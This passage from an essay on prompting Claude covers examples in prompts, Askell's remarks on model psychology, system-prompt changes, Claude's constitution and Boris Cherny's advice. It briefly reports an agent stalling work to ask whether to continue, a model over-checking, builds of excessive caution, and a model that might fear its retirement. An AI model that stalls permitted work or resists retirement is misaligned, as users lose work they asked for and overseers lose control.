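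By July 2026 the Claude Code team had removed examples from the system prompt for its newest models. Shihipar's article was about examples of how to use tools, the functions through which Claude does things like update a to-do list. Anthropic had found that these examples confined the newest models to "a certain exploration space", and he recommended designing the tools more clearly instead. For instance, if items in a to-do list can only be marked "pending", "in progress" or "completed", those names hint at how to use the list. Willison's summary, that examples are no longer best practice, is broader than what Shihipar wrote.

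Anthropic's general advice has changed less. As of December 2026, *Prompting best practices* still describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It recommends covering edge cases and varying the examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. In June, the same page still suggested three to five examples. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* more cautiously advises starting with one example and adding more only if the output still isn't right.

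These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the examples serve different purposes. Claude Code has to handle almost any programming request, and an example of one good approach can discourage a better one. The shop's prompt permits only two answers, so its examples can show the boundary between them without limiting the model's creativity. The model could still learn the wrong lesson, perhaps that any email mentioning an earlier email is suspect, so the author should include examples on both sides of the boundary.

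The published results don't establish how well borderline examples work on current models. Anthropic cut over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding tests, but it removed rules and repeated instructions along with the examples. In guidance that Willison quotes, OpenAI reported that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of its internal coding tests, but it also recommends several kinds of cuts at once. Neither company reported the effect of removing only the borderline examples. The shop could test this on its own prompt by deleting the two emails and running the test set again.

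## Later advice and more capable models, 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Askell answered questions from the public in a video for Anthropic. Much of the video was about Claude's character and welfare, but some of her answers also apply to writing for models. According to TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare* (2025), a summary of the video, she said that models have read a vast amount about people but only a "tiny sliver" about being an AI. Much of that sliver is negative or comes from science fiction, and all of it is out of date.

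A model may therefore apply human ideas to itself where they don't fit. For example, if the closest human parallel to a company retiring a model is death, the model might respond with fear. A year earlier, Askell had told Fridman that people often don't treat models enough like humans. Both points can be true, because imagining a human reader is a good way to predict how a prompt's wording will come across but doesn't help much with understanding a model's own circumstances. Where those matter, the prompt's author may have to explain them, as the Claude 3 system prompt did with the date.

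### Criticism and courtesy

Askell also said in the video that she had seen newer models fall into "criticism spirals" when they talked to each other, almost as if they expected people to be negative. She thought they might be learning this from conversations and from online discussions of model updates, and worried that it could make them self-critical and afraid of doing wrong.

The following April, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'* said she advises users to say what they want instead of what they don't want, give Claude permission to disagree, and correct mistakes calmly, because a harsh start can make Claude hedge and apologize for the rest of the conversation. The article doesn't cite an interview, and embeds an X thread by Ole Lehmann about her views. TeamDay's summary includes the spirals but none of these tips, so some of the tips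 may be Lehmann's.

The tip about positive instructions has some support from elsewhere at Anthropic. After his July 2026 talk with the Claude Code team, Willison noted that lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the newest models' work. In 2024 Askell had found that forbidding an exact phrase such as "Certainly" helped. This may still work for a few phrases, because one banned word constrains a model much less than a page of prohibitions, though the models have changed since 2024.

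In the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that Claude doesn't need to apologize to someone who is unnecessarily insulting and "can insist on kindness and dignity" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic added the same line to the prompts for two other models in the same month.

In October 2026, Valentine asked Askell whether people should be polite to Claude. Askell recommended respect, partly because nobody can be sure whether models are conscious and partly for the user's own sake. She said that people are used to dealing only with people and tools, and that nobody treats a hammer like a respected colleague, but a hammer doesn't talk like a person. She didn't promise that politeness would produce better answers, and her reasons would hold even if insults had no effect on Claude's work.

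In the same interview she described what she does with Claude as "model psychologizing". To understand one of Claude's reactions, she thinks about its training and her own wording, much as a therapist might trace a person's reaction to their childhood. Her sample question was "Were you hesitant because I phrased that in a way that sounded slightly harmful?" She had given Fridman the same advice, to look for the cause of a refusal in the prompt.

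### Cautions and patches in the system prompt

Anthropic's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations that most users will never have. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and to point them towards human help. Some users worried that such guidance made Claude treat normal behavior as illness. For example, a warning about delusions might lead a model to see them in ordinary enthusiasm.

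Users also complained about "long conversation reminders", extra instructions that Claude received once a chat had gone on for some time. One person quoted by UX Magazine said every long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Others described Claude changing from a collaborator into a critic. These complaints suggest that Anthropic's test set for such a reminder should include plenty of long, harmless conversations, though they can't establish how common the problem was, since people who noticed nothing had no reason to write in.

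Another instruction disappeared because the model no longer needed it. Language models read text in chunks that are often several letters long, and they used to be bad at counting the letters in a word. Claude's prompt in early May 2025, as quoted by Willison (2025), included an instruction to number each letter before answering. Breunig (2025) found that the Claude 4 prompt no longer had this instruction or one against hackneyed imagery in poems. He asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", and it still answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly moved these fixes into training, as had happened with "Certainly". However, "strawberry" is a famous example, so a model could get it right and still miscount a less familiar word.

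### A constitution that gives reasons

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. Its listed authors include "several Claude models". Willison estimates that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

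In February, Askell discussed how she wrote the document with two legal scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Anthropic published the document partly so that outsiders can tell whether a fault in Claude was intended, but she described Claude as almost the primary audience. The document explains to Claude what its situation is, what Anthropic hopes it will be like, and why.

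As an example of what goes wrong with rules, Askell described one requiring Claude to always give a distressed person a particular list of resources. The person may live in a country where those services don't exist, or may need something else at that moment, and whoever writes the rule has to foresee all such cases. She also worried that a model trained to follow the rule when it doesn't help might conclude that it is the kind of entity that follows simple rules instead of caring about the person, and then behave that way elsewhere.

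If the constitution explains the goal, Claude can use its own judgment in cases nobody foresaw. Askell said this seems to work better in practice, though she gave no figures. The constitution still has a few firm prohibitions, for actions so harmful that something must have gone badly wrong if Claude is tempted by them. Relying on judgment makes it harder to say when Claude has violated the constitution. Askell thought a body of "case law" might help, describing difficult situations and how Claude should have reasoned about each.

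Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, rather than giving it to Claude at the start of a conversation like a system prompt. Askell described three ways it does this. The first is training that teaches the model what the document contains. In the second, the model invents conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, then reads the full text and thinks about how its guidance applies, and Anthropic uses the results as training data. The third is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its responses. A model that has been given the constitution compares several responses and judges which fits the document best.

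As with other fine-tuning, the effects also reach programmers who use Claude without Anthropic's system prompt. But if a passage turns out badly, Anthropic has to change the constitution and retrain the model.

Askell connected the constitution to prompting by saying that smarter models benefit from as much context as you can give them, though people are tempted to give them very little. Companies, she said, don't hire people and then tell them nothing about the job. This is similar to her 2024 example of a temporary worker, but she added that the constitution might get shorter as models come to understand its goals.

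In a podcast interview transcribed by StationLM, Askell said that explaining to models what it is to be good may not be enough, but that it felt necessary to try.

### Learning an idea through a fable

In a spring 2026 interview, Askell described a prompt she uses to understand unfamiliar ideas. The wording now in circulation comes from other people's reports. *One Anthropic Researcher's Prompt Changed How I Use AI Forever* (blobxiaoyao, 2026) gives a version that the blogger had "cleaned up". The user names a concept and asks for a fable that embodies it without naming it. Ideally, the reader begins to recognize the concept only near the end. A short explanation follows, naming the concept and connecting it to the main events of the story.

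Simpson's paradox, one of the concepts the blogger tried, suits this well. In an invented fable, a village has two healers. Last year the old one cured 59 of her 100 patients and the young one cured 80 of his, so the villagers decide to send everyone to him. Then a girl asks how ill the patients had been. The old healer had treated 80 gravely ill patients and cured 40, while the young one had treated 20 and cured 8. Of the mild cases, she had cured 19 of 20 and he had cured 72 of 80. She was better with both kinds of patient, and her total was lower only because she had accepted most of the hard cases. The explanation after the fable would be that combining groups of different sizes can reverse a comparison.

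The reader makes the villagers' mistake and sees it corrected before learning the concept's name. The blogger tried the method on half a dozen concepts and found the fables more effective than definitions each time, but didn't measure what anyone remembered. They also warned that the method may not work for purely mathematical abstractions, which have no characters or decisions to build a story from.

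A bigger problem is that someone new to an idea can't easily tell whether the story fits it. If the young healer had lied about his cures, the fable might be just as enjoyable but would illustrate a different idea. The blogger suggests asking the model afterwards what the story failed to capture. That should catch some errors, but checking the story against a textbook would catch more.

### How much careful prompting still matters

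Askell predicted at the 2024 roundtable that the model would eventually prompt the user. A model can do this now if asked. In a sheet for an Anthropic course, Dakan and Feller (2025) suggest telling Claude your goal and asking it to help with the prompt, which they call "perhaps the most powerful technique of all".

However, Claude doesn't always ask questions unprompted. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* uses the word "unknowns" for the differences between what the user has described and what the work involves. When Claude encounters one, it has to guess what the user wants, and longer jobs involve more guesses. The guide's author found Fable to be the first model whose work was limited mainly by his ability to clarify these unknowns. Some emerge only deep into the job, so questions at the start won't settle everything. Constant questions aren't a solution either. Claude Code's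 users complained about it stopping halfway to ask whether to continue.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, took a more relaxed view of prompting in July 2026. He advises people to treat the model like a coworker, and thinks clear instructions and a way to check the work matter more than prompting tricks, according to *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* (Montti, 2026). Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave to the startup investor Y Combinator, adds that a good task description includes the goal, the constraints and what counts as finished, and that the model needs a way to test its own results, such as screenshots. Cherny's example was a single prompt that had Claude rewrite a whole codebase in another programming language, Rust, which took 11 days.

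That is an impressive result from one prompt, but a rewrite is unusually easy to describe because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Claude can also compare the two programs. The chart grader in the hospital example has no such reference, because no file describes what would confuse a busy manager.

Cherny's advice is closer to Askell's than the headline suggests. When people asked in February why Anthropic was still hiring programmers, his answer began "Someone has to prompt the Claudes" (Willison, 2026). He also recommends deleting custom instructions every six months and restoring only those that address a repeated failure, much as Askell starts a system prompt from messages the model handles badly. Huxiu reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, Claude did better with instructions removed. One likely reason is that old instructions conflict. Anthropic found requests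 that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder.

Knowing the habits of a particular model still helps. Anthropic now has nine guides for its recent models, covering topics including how literally Claude Sonnet 5 follows instructions, Claude Opus 5's tendency to check its work too much, and a caution that builds up in Claude Fable 5.2. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. In the same guidance, Anthropic tells developers to retest any technique measured on one model before using it on another.

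Context that only the user has still matters. Anthropic lists code ownership among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models, and telling the model who owns the code changes how it edits. A human contractor would also treat a file differently depending on whether it belonged to the client or to another team that had never heard of the project.

An invented prompt for a programming job shows the difference between tricks and context:

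> You are a world-class engineer. Think step by step and NEVER make mistakes. Our search page is too slow. Please get it under one second on the test database. It uses a date library that belongs to the payments team, who are about to release a new version, so don't change that.

The first two sentences could probably be cut. They contain nothing about the job, and the studies of personas give little reason to expect the compliment to make the work more accurate. The time limit is worth keeping because Claude can test against it. The last sentence may be the most valuable, since the quickest fix might well be in the date library.

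Claude could find some of this without being told. If the project has a file that lists which team owns what, the author needn't repeat it. Anthropic advises leaving out anything Claude can find in the files and using the space for traps in the code and opinions particular to the team. For matters of taste, such as what makes a good interface between two programs, it suggests writing a rubric that other copies of Claude can use to check the work. As models get access to more files and retain more from earlier sessions, users will have less to explain. But if the payments team agreed on its release over lunch, someone will still have to write that down.
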